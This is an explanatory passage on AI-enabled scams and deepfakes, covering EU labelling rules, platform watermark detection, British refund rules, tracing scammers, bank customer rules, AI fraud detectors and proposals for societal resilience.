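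The law exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a deepfake as a hobby doesn't have to label it. Someone who regularly makes money from deepfakes counts as a professional, which seems to include career fraudsters. They will ignore the labelling rule, but the duty on AI companies could still affect them, because the companies' tools should mark the fakes unless the fraudsters use software that leaves the marks out or removes them afterwards.

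Those marks can protect people only if platforms, phone companies and banks look for them. Platforms may now receive more marked content than when Rijsbosch and colleagues published their results in September, before the December deadline for older AI systems. But the uploads in their test already carried standard marks, and the platforms still missed 39% of them.

### Refunds

Refunds depend mostly on how the money moved and who ordered the payment, and the rules are the same whether the scammer used a cloned voice or an ordinary lie. A British customer who sends a domestic transfer to a fake adviser can usually claim a refund either way, while an American who makes the transfer herself generally can't. The rules that EU negotiators have agreed would cover a customer deceived by someone posing as her bank, but not by someone posing as her son.

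Britain's refund rule also leaves gaps where AI-linked losses may be largest. Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-linked losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Someone in Britain who paid a similar scammer through a crypto exchange, or sent the money abroad, would have no claim under the rule.

The measured fall in British scam losses covers all kinds of scam. Frontier Economics expects that AI would have increased losses without the rule, which is one reason it thinks its estimate of the rule's benefits is too low. It couldn't measure how much fraud AI would have added.

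A voter misled by a faked recording has nobody to claim compensation from. She made no payment that a bank could trace or reverse, and no firm held her vote in an account. She can't vote again, and because the ballot is secret, she can't prove that the recording changed her choice. A reader who believed a fake photograph also has nobody to claim from, and the resulting false belief has no monetary value.

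The social media platform that showed her the fake is the closest thing to the bank that received stolen money. Under EU law, the largest platforms are supposed to reduce risks like this, but that doesn't compensate her. A penalty wouldn't either, but it could still help. Britain's refund rule seems to have worked mainly by making fraud expensive for banks, and fining platforms that fail to label deepfakes might put similar pressure on them. This inference from payments is shaky, because misled voters are much harder to count than stolen pounds.

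### Finding the culprit

One American bank seems to have kept more of its defrauded customers when it could name a culprit, but naming one is likely to be harder when software talks to the victims. A security executive told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that his team had spent years listening in on a West African scam call centre when, in 2024, AI-generated voices replaced the familiar voices of 12 employees. This is one company's anecdote, but it shows what investigators could lose when AI replaces human callers, who have recognisable voices, can testify against their boss and can be in only one place at a time.

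Catching culprits is harder across borders, because a victim's local police can't arrest someone in another country. Victims who try to find the culprit themselves may be cheated again, for example by fake versions of the FBI's complaint centre.

Thieves who use AI still need somewhere to put the money, so investigators can follow it through mule accounts. Thailand's account freezes show that tracing money too far can do harm. A watermark may also identify the AI tool that made a fake, but not the person who used it. If nobody finds the thief, the bank can still explain how the fraud worked, though nobody has tested whether that persuades customers who fell for a cloned voice to stay.

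### Telling people what a genuine caller never asks for

In Annan's experiment in Ghana, customers who learned the official fees could check an agent's charge without judging whether he seemed honest, and overcharging fell sharply. A bank can give its customers a similar rule, for example that its staff will never ask them to move money to a safe account or read out a code. The rule works equally well against a clumsy caller and a perfect voice clone because it concerns what the caller asks for, not how the caller sounds. The same FBI alert that recommends code words also advises people to look for distorted hands and unrealistic teeth, advice that will go out of date like other training in spotting flaws.

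Annan's agents in Ghana knew that their customers had the information, and they had shops and reputations to lose. An anonymous caller whose target knows the rule just calls someone else. The part of the effect that came from agents behaving better therefore won't carry over, but the part that came from customers protecting themselves might.

People sometimes break safety rules they know. In a survey of 1,696 American adults, AARP found that most recognised common scam tactics, yet encounters with fraud remained common, and it concluded that education isn't enough on its own. Companies also have to follow their own rules. If a bank tells customers never to share a code over the phone, but its real fraud team sometimes calls and asks for one, customers learn that the rule has exceptions, and a thief can claim that his call is one of them.

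### AI that detects fraud

Banks and phone companies can use AI too, and it may help them detect deception better than the people they protect can. Erscoi and Kinnunen cite tests in which software detected synthetic speech well under controlled conditions, while untrained, inattentive listeners did little better than chance. Software can also monitor every call without being affected by fatigue or fear.

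An imperfect detector can still be useful for choosing which calls to check. In the worked example, if 10 calls in 1,000 are fake, a customer who believes every call loses 2,000, and one who checks every call spends 1,000. If software flags nine of the ten fakes and mistakenly flags 50 of the 990 genuine calls, a customer who checks only the flagged calls spends 59 and loses 200 to the missed fake, for a total of 259. These detection rates are invented, and real ones may be worse. LeeYouk notes that image detectors still struggle with new AI generators and with files that websites have compressed. Thieves can also test their fakes against a detector before using them.

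British phone networks already use AI to filter scam texts. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) examines 1.35 million reports that users sent to one network over four months in 2024, mostly about texts that had got past its filters. Of about 530,000 different texts, 40% were scams and 35% were spam. A lot clearly gets through, but the reports can't show how much the filters stopped. The researchers sorted the texts with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which mostly agreed with their own classification of 384 sampled scam texts into known types. An AI model can therefore recognise many of the scams that filters miss, at least after users have reported them.

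Software could also warn people during a call. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants followed a simulated phishing call through five stages, and only some received AI alerts. Such a test can examine whether people intend to hang up, but without the panic of someone who thinks she is about to lose her savings.

Banks may be best placed to stop AI-enabled deception, because they can see the payment as well as the story behind it. An unusually large transfer to a new account looks equally suspicious whether a human or an AI clone persuaded the customer to make it. The fall in British losses to impersonators fits this argument, although UK Finance's figures don't show how much AI-based monitoring contributed. Frontier Economics found that the refund rule strengthened the business case for anti-fraud technology. A phone company has less reason to buy such technology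 if it pays nothing when a scam call gets through.

### Proposals for resilience

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems exist becomes harder as more companies can build them. They concluded that governments should also invest in adaptation, which means limiting the damage as harmful uses spread. They sorted the possible measures into those that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy their effects, and used election manipulation as one example. By that scheme, a duty to mark AI-made content might help avoid some misuse, a call-back is a defence and a refund is a remedy. Voters have defences against deception but hardly any remedy once misled, so protecting them depends more on the defences.

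Later work is more specific about where to start. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes signing content where authenticity matters most, including official announcements, widely read news, election information, court evidence and payment approvals, and accepts that the rest of the internet will stay unreliable. Young and colleagues suggest that apps by default show the public only high-confidence provenance results and leave the doubtful ones to investigators. Both proposals would help people recognise genuine content without asking them to judge everything else, though neither has been tested in a trial that measured trust.

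*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* goes further and recommends treating any image or recording as potentially fake until someone has verified it. That is sensible for a phone call about money, where, in the worked example, checking is worthwhile if more than one call in 200 is fake. But if believing a fake is only five times as bad as the trouble of checking, as it might be with a silly video, checking is worthwhile only when more than one video in five is fake. People who checked everything would spend most of their effort on things that could hardly hurt them, and would probably stop checking before a harmful call came.
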